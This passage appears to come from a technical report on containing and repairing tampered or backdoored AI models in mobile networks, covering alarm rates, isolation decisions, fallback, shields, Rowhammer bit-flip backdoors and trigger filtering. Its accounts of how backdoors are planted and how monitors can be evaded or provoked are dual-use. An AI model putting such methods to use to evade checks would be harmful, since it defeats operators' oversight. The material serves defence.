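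In the last three rows, the trusted copy would have congested the cell too, so reinstalling it won't help. The operator has to fix false measurements at their source and retrain the model to correct for drift. If the approved model is at fault, the operator can replay the same inputs on the previous version to check whether the latest release introduced the fault.

Results can also seem to conflict when tampering and drift occur together, for instance when an attacker alters a model just after a new stadium opens. The hash would then reveal the tampering, while the input check would indicate drift.

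### False alarms among ten thousand models

An operator that checks each of its 10,000 models once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, those checks produce 1,440 false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the work fills 30 eight-hour shifts.

Real attacks would be hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose an attacker alters one model for an hour, and each check has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change. The operator gets 54 true alarms that day and 1,440 false ones, so only 3.6 per cent of the alarms are true. Grouping the alarms by model helps, because 54 alarms from one model in an hour would stand out. But a concert or a new cell can also cause a long run of alarms from one model.

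A second signal can reduce the number much further. Suppose the operator acts only if both the activations and the actions look abnormal, and each signal has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If the signals are independent, both will be wrong at once in one check in 100 million:

0.0001 × 0.0001 × 14,400,000 = 0.144 false alarms a day

Requiring both signals to agree produces about one false alarm a week, but it also lowers the chance of detection. If each signal detects an altered model 90 per cent of the time, both do so 81 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for an alteration that lasts an hour, since the next check comes a minute later. But the operator will never act on an alteration that affects only one of the signals.

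The calculation fails when the signals share a cause. The number of joint false alarms then depends on how often the second signal is wrong when the first is already wrong:

| Second signal is wrong, given that the first is | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| 0.01% of the time (independent) | 0.14 |
| 1% of the time | 14 |
| 20% of the time | 288 |
| Always | 1,440 |

The new cell in the experiment by Yu and colleagues disturbed two models at once. If a similar upgrade affected 100 models, and each raised an alarm every minute for the 20 minutes that retraining took, it would cause 2,000 false alarms, more than a normal day's total. An operator could ignore behavioural alarms during planned work, but an attacker who knew the schedule could attack during it. Hash checks can continue during this work, because adding a cell doesn't change the weights of the models already running.

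An attacker can also defeat two signals at once if both use the same measurements, because false measurements can make both look normal. If the audit xApp runs on the same host as the xApp it watches, an attacker who controls that host can interfere with both xApps.

Pairing a behavioural signal with a hash is therefore better than pairing it with another behavioural signal. Each behavioural alarm can trigger a hash check automatically. The 2025 FlexRIC prototype took 6 ms to check a small xApp, so 1,440 extra checks a day would take less than nine seconds of computing time. If the hash matches, an automatic replay can follow, so that staff have both results before they start work.

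Even these two signals are not fully independent. If a legitimate update changes a model's behaviour and nobody updates its reference hash, both signals will raise a false alarm. Checking the hash against every approved version, not just the expected one, prevents most of these false alarms.

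## Containing a suspect model while the network keeps running

Replaying recorded inputs can take minutes, and a suspect model keeps making decisions during that time unless something stops it. But stopping a sound model also harms the service, so after an alarm the operator has to choose between isolating the model at once and checking it again first.

### Isolate now or check again

The choice depends on the strength of the evidence, the power of the model, the cost of losing it and the quality of the fallback, which is the conventional algorithm or simpler model that takes over. The operator can turn these into five numbers:

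- p is the probability that the model is altered, given the evidence so far.
- H is the extra loss per minute if an altered model stays in control instead of the fallback.
- F is the extra loss per minute if the fallback replaces a sound model.
- S is the one-off loss from switching to the fallback and back.
- t is the length of the second check in minutes.

Checking first costs p × H × t on average. Isolating first costs (1 − p) × (F × t + S), because the switch was unnecessary only if the model was sound. If the model is altered, the operator has to switch sooner or later anyway, so that cost is the same in both cases. Immediate isolation is better when:

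pHt > (1 − p)(Ft + S)

The table applies this to two invented cases, with losses measured in dropped connections. The 3.6 per cent in the second case is the share of alarms that were true in the earlier example with 10,000 models.

| | Traffic-steering xApp | NWDAF load forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two failed hash checks | One behavioural alarm |
| p | 95% | 3.6% |
| H | 200 | 10 |
| F | 5 | 4 |
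| S | 20 | 50 |
| t | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Expected loss if the operator checks first | 1,900 | 3.6 |
| Expected loss if it isolates first | 3.5 | 87 |
| Isolation is better if p exceeds | 3.4% | 47% |

The operator should isolate the xApp immediately. The forecast can stay in service during the second check, because it affects the network only through other core functions and its fallback is expensive.

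In deciding whether to isolate a suspect model, the time a second check takes matters as much as the evidence. A hash check of a small xApp takes milliseconds, so it should come before any isolation based on behaviour alone. Only slower checks, such as replay, require a choice between isolating the model immediately and waiting for the result.

Averages can mislead in two ways. A model with a backdoor does no harm until the trigger occurs, so the operator should base H on what the model could do, not on what it has done so far. If the worst outcome is very serious, such as lost emergency calls, isolation may be right even when waiting has the lower average loss.

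The network can also delay some actions instead of the model. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) argue in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* that the component that carries out an AI agent's request needs clear rules for when to execute it, hold it for more evidence or reject it. Holding a request suits slow decisions, such as switching off a cell to save energy, but not an xApp on a 10 ms loop, whose commands would be out of date before the evidence arrived.

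### Graded responses in O-RAN

Alimohammadi and colleagues include five responses in their proposal for attesting rApps and xApps:

| Response | What happens to the application |
|---|---|
| Reduced privileges | It loses access to some interfaces or settings until it passes a check |
| Removal from the control loop | It stays under observation but no longer controls the network |
| Quarantine | It moves to a controlled state for inspection or another attestation |
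| Deactivation | The platform disables it through life-cycle management and notifies the SMO |
| Re-onboarding | It returns through the normal installation procedure after validation |

An operator doesn't have to take these steps in order. A late answer to a hash challenge might justify only reduced privileges, while two failed hashes from the traffic-steering xApp justify removing it from the control loop at once. An xApp outside the loop can still receive measurements and calculate decisions, which the operator can compare with the fallback's decisions. Deactivation ends this comparison and can erase the altered weights from memory, so the operator should copy the weights first.

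In this proposal, the SMO sets the policy in advance and the RIC carries out the responses. The policy specifies how often to check, how many failures or how long a delay to tolerate, and what to do when a limit is exceeded. The RIC can then act without waiting for the SMO, and reports the result afterwards. If an attacker controls the RIC's host, the SMO has to act from outside it, for example by instructing the base stations to ignore that RIC's commands.

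Some of these steps could build on O-RAN's existing rules and tests. But Alimohammadi and colleagues note that nobody has fully defined the conditions for each response or where it fits in life-cycle management. The attestation service that would trigger the responses isn't standardised either, so two vendors' RICs could react differently to the same failed hash check.

O-RAN applications prove their access rights with OAuth 2.0 tokens, which typically remain valid until they expire. An xApp may therefore keep its old rights for some time after its privileges are reduced, unless the platform can revoke its token or issues only short-lived ones.

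In *Towards AI-Native RAN*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), most of them from the operator China Mobile, call for standard procedures by which phones, base stations and management systems can send each other instructions to retrain a model, change its version or return to a method without AI. China Mobile has tested AI functions on more than 5,000 base stations.

### Fallback for air-interface models

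3GPP has gone further than O-RAN in defining fallback, mainly for models that perform poorly. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* proposes two control loops. In the fast loop, a controller in the radio network activates, deactivates and switches models or returns to a conventional method. In the slower loop, a management system validates, replaces and retrains the models.

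Release 19 covers AI for beam management, channel prediction and positioning. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* sets out the procedure for a beam-management model in a phone, which also applies, with small differences, to channel prediction:

1. The phone tells the base station which AI functions it supports.
2. The base station sends the configuration for one of them.
3. The phone reports whether it can use the function in the present conditions. If the configuration asks for periodic channel reports, the phone then activates the function automatically.
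4. The base station starts performance monitoring, and the phone sends either measurements or performance scores that it has calculated.
5. The base station decides whether to keep the function active.

If conditions change so that the function no longer applies, the phone informs the base station rather than switching the function off itself. The base station "should" then deactivate or release it. When the model is in the base station, the base station monitors it and makes the decision, and 3GPP specifies that the base station does not inform the phone.

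This procedure can contain an altered model, but 3GPP did not write it for that purpose. 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) defines a function as a configuration for inference, so the base station can turn the function off without knowing which weights the phone uses. The phone considers model availability, among other things, when it judges whether a function applies. A modem that finds a failed signature could therefore withdraw the model and report the function as inapplicable. However, altered software could omit that report and send the base station falsely good scores. Raw measurements give the base station more to check, though the software could falsify those too.

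The fallback depends on the model's function. The phone can measure the beams directly instead of predicting the best one. The base station can use the latest channel report if it can't rely on a predicted channel. For compressed channel reports, the phone and base station can return to a standard codebook, which is a fixed list of antenna settings from which the phone reports an index.

A network may need to switch models even when performance hasn't dropped. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* describes a simulation in which a phone moved from an area with small city cells to one with large cells. Switching to a compression model trained for large cells improved the SGCS, the similarity score for reconstructed channels, by about 10 per cent. But because the new channel was simpler, the score could rise after the move even with the wrong model, and a controller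 that waited for it to fall would then not have switched.

*A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* says the scope of Release 20 for two-sided compression includes model selection, activation, deactivation, switching and fallback. The phone's encoder and the base station's decoder have to change together. If the phone returns to the codebook while the base station still runs its decoder, the base station will decode every report incorrectly.

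### How quickly fallback has to take effect

*AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) lists reliable deployment, mandatory performance reports and rapid fallback to older methods. However, Kumar (2026) points out in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* that the Release 19 and 20 work items set no time limit for switching or fallback.

Kumar simulated the effect of delay in a simplified model of one cell. Each of 150 trained controllers of varying quality replaced a trusted one just as conditions changed, and each was tested with 20 patterns of random noise. When the new controller stayed in control whatever happened, the average service shortfall was 47.0, in units that combine the size and duration of violations.

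Returning to the trusted controller when performance fell below a threshold cut the shortfall to 20.5. Delaying the return command by five control steps raised the shortfall to 46.3, which removed nearly all the benefit. A gradual method did better by mixing the two controllers' actions and giving the new one less weight when the cell became unstable. Its shortfall was 7.6 with no delay, 35.0 with a five-step delay and 44.4 with a 40-step delay.

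The steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, and none of the controllers had altered weights, so the results don't give a time limit for a real network. But they suggest that a fallback that works in a test without delays could be almost useless if the command arrives late.

Kumar suggests preparing the alternatives in advance with the usual configuration messages, and switching to them with a short low-level command if measurements show that those messages are too slow. 5G already changes cells this way. Each device should also have a fallback that it can start by itself if coordination fails. Release 19 does not provide one for when a function becomes inapplicable.

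### Fallback in the RIC and the core

If the traffic-steering xApp stops, the base stations can return to the A3 rule. This rule keeps phones connected, but it compares only signal strengths and ignores how busy the cells are. It should run in the base stations so that it still works if the RIC fails.

Stopping the xApp doesn't undo its earlier commands. If an altered xApp has raised the A3 margin from 3 to 30 decibels, the fallback rule will still use 30. The base station therefore needs to load separate, trusted settings when it switches to the fallback. For the slicing agent, these could be fixed shares of capacity for each type of traffic.

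In the core, other functions can request forecasts from a second NWDAF instance. This helps only if that instance runs a different or verified model, since both instances may have retrieved the same altered model from the repository. The second instance also needs enough capacity for the extra requests.

An operator can replace a suspect model's forecasts with a static policy, such as reserving a fixed amount of signalling capacity for each hour of the week. This wastes capacity in quiet hours and makes no allowance for unusual events, but it doesn't depend on any model. Each function that uses the forecasts needs its own static policy, or it may keep acting on the last forecast it received.

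3GPP uses the term "deactivation" in slightly different ways. In its radio specifications, the base station deactivates a configured function, while in its management definitions the term refers to disabling a component's ability to run inference. A draft study by 3GPP (2025) compares how its working groups use this and other AI terms. Until the groups agree on a meaning, an operator should test what each product does when it receives a deactivation command.

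### Limiting actions before anyone confirms tampering

*VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) lets AI agents propose actions but not carry them out. A set of fixed rules, called the shield, approves each proposal, changes it to fit the limits, or replaces it.

The example divides a cell's capacity once a second among mobile broadband, traffic that needs short delays, and AI traffic. One agent looks at radio conditions and the other at service quality, and the system combines their proposals. The shield then applies these rules:

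- Broadband gets at least 20 per cent of the capacity, short-delay traffic 25 per cent and AI traffic 10 per cent.
- Under stress, such as outdated measurements or an attack warning, the minimum for short-delay traffic rises to 40 per cent.
- No share may change by more than 20 percentage points in one step.
- If measurements are outdated, very unlike the familiar ones or accompanied by an attack warning, or if radio conditions are severe, the shield ignores the proposal. It combines 45 per cent of the previous shares with 55 per cent of a safe setting of 28, 55 and 17 per cent.

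For example, if the previous shares were 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the fallback changes them to 42.4, 41.5 and 16.1 per cent. Short-delay traffic gains capacity quickly, but the other services don't lose theirs all at once.

Basaran and Dressler simulated the radio network on one computer and ran four controllers on another. They compared the controllers on the same data, which included steady traffic, bursts of low-latency traffic, changing radio channels and unreliable measurements. The delay columns show the 95th and 99th percentile delays for the low-latency traffic.

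| Controller | Throughput | 95% within | 99% within | Short-delay violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 132.25 Mbps | 2.43 ms | 5.34 ms | 2.05% |
| One agent | 133.77 Mbps | 22.24 ms | 77.69 ms | 7.30% |
| Two agents, no shield | 132.75 Mbps | 2.52 ms | 3.43 ms | 1.66% |
| VeriRAN | 130.32 Mbps | 2.20 ms | 2.43 ms | 0.40% |

Compared with the same two agents without a shield, VeriRAN cut violations by about three quarters and throughput by 1.8 per cent. The violation rate with the shield was still 0.40 per cent, although the introduction claims that the shield eliminates violations. Fixed shares also did much better on delay than the single agent, with only about 1 per cent less throughput. A simple fallback may therefore reduce performance less than an operator expects.

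None of the tests altered an agent's weights, but the rules would apply in the same way to an altered agent. If it proposed no capacity for short-delay traffic, the shield would still reserve at least 25 per cent. The shield's rules don't depend on why a proposal is dangerous, so the shield limits the damage before any check has found the cause.

Such limits reduce H in the earlier formula. Suppose the only evidence against the traffic-steering xApp is a behavioural alarm, with p at 3.6 per cent. The network loses 72 connections on average if the xApp stays in service during a ten-minute check, and 67 if the operator isolates it first, so isolation is slightly better. If a cap on the number of phones sent to any one cell reduces H from 200 to 20, the network loses only 7 connections during the check, and the operator can keep the xApp in service.

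An altered agent can still do harm within the limits, for instance by always giving a busy service its minimum share. The shield also has to be out of the attacker's reach, but in the VeriRAN test it ran on the same computer as the agents.

Fixed limits don't stop a harmful action that falls within them. *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks* (2025) proposes a separate verifier that compares the predicted results of an AI policy with its own baselines and forwards the policy only if they agree. This could catch such an action, but the comparison takes time and the verifier's predictions can be wrong. Fixed limits suit every decision on a fast loop, while the slower comparison suits policies that stay in force for minutes or hours.

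### Alarms that an attacker provokes

Automatic responses give attackers a new way to do damage by making the network disable a sound model. False measurements can set off a behavioural alarm even when the model's weights are unchanged. In VeriRAN, outdated measurements alone trigger the fallback, so an attacker who could delay measurement reports might reduce capacity for broadband users.

An attacker might also forge a fallback or switch command. Kumar notes that 5G does not protect the integrity of messages below a certain protocol layer, so a fast fallback command sent there would need its own protection, including against the replay of old commands. A forged fallback only removes the benefit of the AI model, but a forged switch can select a poor model from the prepared set or, for two-sided models, leave the two halves mismatched. An attacker can also block a genuine command, which is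 another reason for a local fallback that starts after a timeout.

Missing evidence has to count as a failure, but if every late answer disabled an xApp, an attacker could disable many xApps by overloading the RIC. A reasonable compromise is to limit the xApp's actions after a late answer and repeat the check over another connection. Removing the xApp from the control loop should require evidence that an attacker can't provoke as easily, such as two wrong hashes or no valid answer after several attempts.

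### Many sites switching at once

If 1,000 sites run the same model and somebody forgets to update the reference hash, all of them can fail the check within seconds even though every model is sound. If each site then switches to the fallback and moves 500 phones, the network has to handle 500,000 handovers almost at once, which could cause an outage.

A rate limit prevents this. At 20 sites a minute, the whole switch takes 50 minutes. But each site waits 25 minutes on average, and if the alteration is real and each loses 200 connections a minute while waiting, the total reaches five million. Limits on actions can start everywhere immediately, because they don't move any phones. If they reduce the loss to 20 connections a minute per site, the total falls to 500,000. While the switch is under way, a person can find out whether the cause is an attack or a forgotten reference, and either speed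 up the switch or stop it.

### Switching back and forth

A model can also alternate between service and fallback. The system removes the model after an alarm, and the symptoms disappear because the model no longer controls anything. The system therefore restores it, and the alarm returns. If each cycle takes a minute and drops 20 connections, the site loses 28,800 connections a day from switching alone.

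The standard remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning a model to service than for removing it. The network might remove a model when dropped connections exceed 2 per cent, but restore it only after a clean hash check, a successful replay and a waiting time. If the wait starts at ten minutes and doubles after each relapse, the model can return at most seven times in a day, and the network loses about 140 connections in total. However, an attacker could exploit the long waits by provoking eight alarms, which would keep a sound model out of service for most of the day. After the third return, a person should investigate the source of the alarms instead of letting the wait grow.

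### Which decisions need a person

People are too slow to approve every response. An xApp on a 10 ms loop makes 90,000 decisions in the 15 minutes someone might take to answer. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia's Oguz Sunay argues that human judgement belongs in governance and approval, not in every routine decision. Nokia sells network automation, so it has an interest in this view, but the difference in speed supports it here.

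The operator can approve the policy in advance and reserve human decisions for actions that affect many sites or are hard to undo. The values below are starting points that the operator would have to adjust after exercises and real incidents.

| Response | Starts automatically after | Limit | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | A behavioural alarm or a late answer | None | If the limits last more than an hour |
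| Removal from the control loop | Two wrong hashes, or no valid answer after several attempts | 20 sites a minute for each model version | If more than 5% of sites fail within ten minutes |
| Return to service | Clean checks and a wait of 10 minutes, doubling each time | Three returns a day | After the third return |
| Deactivation | Never | Not applicable | Always, after copying the evidence |

An attacker who can change these values can turn off the whole defence, so the SMO should require two people to approve any change to them. The RIC should keep the last approved policy if it loses contact with the SMO, because an attacker might cut that connection just before altering a model.

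## Restoring the model and confirming the repair

While the fallback runs the network, the operator can repair the suspect model. The simplest repair is to reload a trusted copy, which completely removes any alteration that exists only in memory. Tol, Islam and colleagues put backdoors into image-recognition models by flipping bits in memory (*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, 2021). The backdoors lasted until the program unloaded the model, because the file in storage never changed. They point out that an existing defence, repeating a calculation when the result looks wrong, doesn't help here because the second calculation uses the same altered weights.

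### The order of the steps

Reloading also erases the altered weights, which are evidence, so the operator should work in this order:

1. Copy the altered weights, the logs and the recorded inputs to another machine.
2. Close the attacker's route of entry.
3. Rebuild the host if the attacker may have controlled it.
4. Fetch the trusted copy and compare it with its signed manifest.
5. Load the copy.
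6. Attest the running model again.
7. Run the model without control authority and examine its decisions.
8. Return control in stages.

The trusted copy should come from the operator's catalogue, since an attacker who reached the server may also have replaced the file on its disk. The second attestation can reveal mistakes made during loading, such as using an old settings file. The trial in step 7 tests whether the model works with the rest of the system, including the measurements it receives and the accelerator it runs on.

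### Why reloading alone can fail

An attacker who still has access can alter the clean copy too. If each repair takes ten minutes and the attacker needs one minute to change the model again, the fallback runs the network for ten minutes out of every eleven, even though the logs record every repair as successful.

What the operator has to close depends on the attacker's position:

| Attacker position | Before reloading | Where to reload |
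|---|---|---|
| Replaces a stored file | Correct the access rights and check the other files in that storage | The same server |
| Issues an update with valid credentials | Block the stolen accounts and replace any stolen signing keys | The same server, with a version approved before the theft |
| Writes to process memory | Fix the flaw or remove the application that exploited it | A new container, preferably on another server |
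| Causes memory faults | Switch on ECC and keep outside applications off that memory | Another server or accelerator |
| Controls the host | Reinstall the host and its firmware, and issue new keys | The rebuilt server or a clean spare, after attestation |

Moving the model to another machine is especially useful after memory faults. Tol and colleagues found that only 0.036 per cent of the memory cells in one tested buffer could be flipped, and that the positions of such cells differ between devices. An attacker who has mapped the weak cells in one server therefore has to repeat the mapping on another.

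If nobody knows how the attacker got in, the operator can move the xApp to a spare server while the investigation continues. The spare should have different administrator accounts and no outside applications. Otherwise the attacker may be able to reach the xApp there too.

### Counters that block old versions

A copy with a valid signature can still be unsafe to reload. Suppose version 4 of the traffic-steering xApp has a flaw that lets an attacker run code, and version 5 fixes it. The signature on version 4 is still valid, so an attacker who can influence which copy the system fetches could use the repair to reinstall version 4 and its flaw.

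A version counter prevents the server from loading an outdated model. The server stores the lowest version number it will accept in a counter inside protected hardware, such as a TPM, which allows the number to increase but never decrease. Before loading a model, the server compares the version in the signed manifest with the counter and refuses anything lower.

A simple counter also blocks rollbacks that the operator wants. If version 7 congests cells and the counter is already at 7, the server will reject version 6. The operator can sign the old model again as version 8, or use a separate security number that rises only when a release fixes a weakness. For example, releases 1 to 4 could have security number 1 and releases 5 to 7 security number 2. With the counter at 2, the operator can return from release 7 to release 5 but not to release 4.

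The operator should raise the counter only after the new release has passed its trial. Otherwise a failed update could leave the server with no working model that it will accept. An attacker who can raise the counter could also lock out every approved model, so each increase should require a signed instruction. Spare servers need the same increases, because one that was switched off at the time will still accept the old version.

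### Repairs without a full copy

At 1 Gbit/s, a 100 MB model takes 0.8 seconds to transfer and a 16 GB model takes 128 seconds. Copying the full model is therefore a practical way to repair most network models. Other methods are mainly useful for large language models and for devices with little storage or a slow connection.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) argues that fully reloading a language model is often impractical because storage and network connections are too slow, and the stored copy may itself be damaged. If a clean model is available, the method runs it and the damaged model on the same input and finds the block of layers where their intermediate results begin to differ. It then compares hashes within that block and restores only the damaged weights. If a 16 GB model had 32 equal blocks, moving one block over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 4 seconds.

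If no clean model is available, the software raises and lowers each block's contribution by up to 40 per cent and measures how much the model's error changes. A damaged block causes an unusually large change, so the software reduces that block's influence. This can make the model usable again, but it doesn't recover the original weights.

Error-correcting codes can recover the exact original weights. SANAI, the method by Rahaman and colleagues that hides check bits in the weights, protects language models with codewords that each cover the four highest bits of 12 weights. Each codeword has 48 data bits and 88 parity bits, and the software can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. An attack that flips only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, so it cannot exceed this limit. In one test on a model with 8 billion weights, the software corrected about 1.17 million flips. The repaired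 weights were identical to the originals, so they would pass a hash check.

The space needed for parity bits limits how much of a model this method can protect. Each protected weight needs 4 × 88/48, or about 7.3, parity bits, and each unprotected weight can hold five. Without extra memory, the method can therefore protect at most 5/(5 + 7.3), or about 41 per cent, of the weights. Protecting only the three highest bits raises the limit to about 48 per cent.

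An attacker who knows the code can try to exceed the limit of 12 errors by flipping several bits in the same weight. On a small language model whose grouping of weights was public, this attack needed about 23 times as many errors as an attack on the undefended model to do the same damage. When the grouping was secret, the software corrected every attack of up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who had the key could still overload some codewords, so the method offers little protection against someone who controls the host.

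**Algebraic recovery.** Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, calculate lost weights from a layer's known inputs and outputs. Suppose an artificial neuron has two unknown weights, a and b. Trusted records show that inputs of 1 and 2 produced 11, and inputs of 3 and 1 produced 13:

a + 2b = 11

3a + b = 13

Only a = 3 and b = 4 satisfy both equations. A real layer has thousands of weights and needs correspondingly more equations. To save space, the software regenerates some of the inputs from a stored random seed.

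Even so, the records for three small image models took up 6.81, 1.51 and 8.50 MB, while full copies took up 6.68, 2.79 and 9.56 MB. The method could rebuild only one damaged layer between each pair of stored checkpoints, and it couldn't fully rebuild most of the convolution layers, which search an image for local patterns. For models of this size, a full copy is the better choice.

LM-Fix, which checks language models with a fixed test input, also rebuilds weights by solving equations. Karamat and colleagues report that it needs up to 5 per cent more memory and warn that its single test input may not reach every weight.

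**Weight reconstruction** reduces the effect of a flipped bit by spreading the change over other weights. Tol and colleagues tested it on ResNet32, an image-recognition model, with a backdoor made from 95 bit flips. Attack success is the share of trigger-containing images that the model put in the attacker's chosen category.

| Condition | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
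| No attack | Not applicable | 92.62% |
| Attack, no defence | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Attack, then Weight Reconstruction | 32.89% | 91.02% |
| Attack by someone who knew the defence | 94.04% | 89.51% |

Even when the attacker did not expect the defence, the backdoor still worked on almost a third of the images with the trigger. When the attacker planned for the defence, the backdoor worked slightly more often than on the undefended model, though accuracy on images without the trigger fell by about two percentage points. That accuracy was close to normal in every case, so an operator who checked nothing else could have thought the repair had worked.

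Later results are better but not directly comparable, because they come from a different attack. In the SANAI tests, the attack tried to make image models confuse one chosen category with another, and its success rate fell from 93–98 per cent to 0–8 per cent. That attack concentrated on the final layer, which SANAI protected. The backdoor attack by Tol and colleagues spreads its flips over the whole model, so many could land in weights that SANAI leaves unprotected.

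*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes another continuous repair method, which corrects weights during inference and requires about 2 to 2.5 times the normal computation. The method is designed for random radiation damage, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would work against deliberate attacks.

Exact repair is better for security because the operator can check the repaired weights against a reference measurement. If the weights don't match, the operator can't tell leftover repair errors from tampering. Approximate repairs are therefore best used to keep a service running until the model can be fully reloaded.

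### When the approved copy is harmful

If the approved model already contains a backdoor, every exact repair restores it. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, propose filtering the measurements that such a model receives. They study xApps trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The operator can't inspect or retrain these xApps. The method has five steps:

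1. The operator runs the xApp in a trusted test environment and records normal measurements. Each record contains eight measurements at 20 points in time, or 160 numbers.
2. The software finds the 20 main patterns in which these numbers vary together.
3. In operation, it rebuilds each new record from those patterns and discards the rest.
4. The xApp makes its decision from the rebuilt record.
5. If the discarded part is larger than in 99 per cent of the normal records, the software raises an alert.

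For example, suppose the filter receives two measurements that are normally equal, and both are 4. If a trigger changes them to 5 and 3, the filter replaces each with their average, 4, which restores the original values. If the trigger changes both to 6, they still fit the normal pattern and pass through unchanged.

Uddin and colleagues tested the filter on recorded O-RAN data with a simple xApp that had one normal action and one harmful one. They planted backdoors with four published methods, and in the main test the filter restored the xApp's full performance against all four. But they had restricted the triggers to the part of the signal that the filter discards, so this result mostly confirms that the filter removes what it is designed to remove.

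In a harder test, the triggers changed the same measurements the xApp relies on, for example by lowering bit rates and raising error rates. The team also tried an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input) trained only on normal records.

| Backdoor method | Part of the trigger outside normal patterns | Performance recovered by the filter | Performance recovered by the autoencoder |
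|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The filter's alerts were also little better than chance for the last three methods. A separate classifier recognised every trigger, but it had learned from records with triggers, which an operator facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

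The recordings of normal measurements have to be free of triggers. When 10 per cent of them were not, recovery from BadRL in the harder test fell from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the software had learned the trigger as a normal pattern.

The filter adds negligible computation, about 6,400 multiplications per decision. Its alerts are a greater burden. If 1 per cent of normal records exceed the threshold, an xApp that makes 100 decisions a second will trigger about one false alert a second.

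Uddin and colleagues did not run the filter on traffic without an attack, so they did not directly measure how much it degrades the xApp's performance in normal operation. The main test provides indirect evidence, because once the filter has completely removed a trigger, the xApp receives the same input as it would from filtered normal traffic. Its score was then within 0.05 of its score on unfiltered normal traffic, while the attacks had lowered the score by about 4 to 5. The filter therefore seems to have little effect on this xApp's normal performance, but a model that makes finer decisions might be affected more by the loss of detail.

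Filtering leaves the backdoor in the model, so it is at best a temporary measure. If the autoencoder's results hold up in a live network, it could keep a valuable xApp in service until a replacement is ready. Where the fallback is good enough, stopping the xApp is safer.

### Retraining or another vendor's model

A retrained model can use the same inputs and commands as the old one, so it is easy to install. Training can take less than half an hour, as it did in the 5G test network with the added cell. But the operator needs the training software and data it has checked, because training on the same poisoned data could recreate the backdoor.

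Training should also start from new weights, because further training of the harmful model may change it too little. In the SANAI tests, check bits hidden in the weights survived ten rounds of further training without error at two of three learning rates. The check bits were not a backdoor, but their survival shows that small details in the weights can outlast retraining.

The operator can switch to another vendor's model without searching for the cause, provided the two vendors did not use the same poisoned data or the same base model. The new model may need different measurements, however, and the operator has to test and adjust it for the network. With two-sided channel compression, the new encoder also needs a matching decoder.

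For a traffic-steering xApp, an operator could keep a second vendor's model approved and ready, which would save most of the integration time. Retraining is usually more practical for NWDAF forecasting models, because they depend on the operator's own data. In both cases, an earlier version of the same model is the quickest replacement, but the operator has to confirm that it predates the backdoor.

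### Acceptance tests after repair

After reloading an exact copy of the original model, the operator can replay recorded inputs and require the same decisions that a trusted copy makes. A retrained model or one from another vendor will legitimately decide some cases differently, so it needs the full set of tests for a new model. Those tests should include the inputs recorded during the incident, since the inputs may contain the trigger.

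Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks*, demonstrate such tests with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. Their xApp identifies which of two applications is producing a user's traffic. The team simulated 10 to 30 devices that used 5G, Wi-Fi and a light-based connection, and examined the model in three ways:

- It classified 99 per cent of the cases correctly.
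- A mathematical check showed that small input changes could not alter the decision in about 51 per cent of the correctly classified cases. In the rest, the check could not rule out a change.
- An analysis of the inputs showed that the amount of data sent over Wi-Fi had the most influence on the decisions.

The operator can then decide whether to deploy the model. After a repair, the operator can compare the same three results with those from the original approval. If accuracy is still 99 per cent but the mathematical check succeeds in only 30 per cent of cases, the model has changed in a way that accuracy alone does not show.

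The trial without control authority must be long enough to expose rare errors. If a repaired model makes one wrong decision in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 independent decisions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. A trial of that size takes 30 seconds on a 10 ms loop and 50 minutes on a 1 s loop. A 30-second trial at night reveals little about how the model handles evening rush traffic, so the operator should also replay recordings from busy periods.

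The operator can then return control to the model in stages, for example for 10 per cent of the phones, then half, then all. Until the last stage, the operator can compare how often connections drop under the model and under the fallback.

### A recovery timeline

The following example assumes a 100 MB model that runs on a 10 ms loop and is checked every five seconds. It also assumes that a clean spare server is available, that the attacker can't reach it, and that no person has to approve the repair. The hash times use the rate from the first FlexRIC prototype, and the loading time is assumed.

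| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Average wait for the next check | 2.5 s |
| Two hash checks | 0.13 s |
| Copying the altered weights as evidence | 0.8 s |
| Moving the trusted copy at 1 Gbit/s | 0.8 s |
| Verifying the copy | 0.07 s |
| Starting the xApp and loading the model | 10 s |
| Attesting the running model | 0.07 s |
| Trial without control authority | 600 s |
| Total before the model regains any control | 614 s |

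The trial takes up 98 per cent of the total time, so slower hashing would hardly matter. Even with the slowest hash function that Alimohammadi and colleagues tested in 2026, each check of a 100 MB model would take up to about 0.4 seconds, adding less than two seconds to the whole timeline.

The altered model controls the network for about 2.6 seconds and makes about 260 decisions. The fallback then controls the network alone for about ten minutes. If the restored model controls 10 per cent of the phones for the next five minutes and half of them for another five, the fallback's share of the work is equivalent to controlling all the phones for seven more minutes.

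The earlier traffic-steering example used assumed rates of 200 extra dropped connections a minute for an altered model and 5 for the fallback. At those rates, the altered model causes about 9 extra drops before the network removes it, and the fallback causes about 86. Checking every second instead of every five would prevent about 7 of these drops, while halving the trial would prevent 25. However, a shorter trial makes it more likely that a faulty model returns to service.

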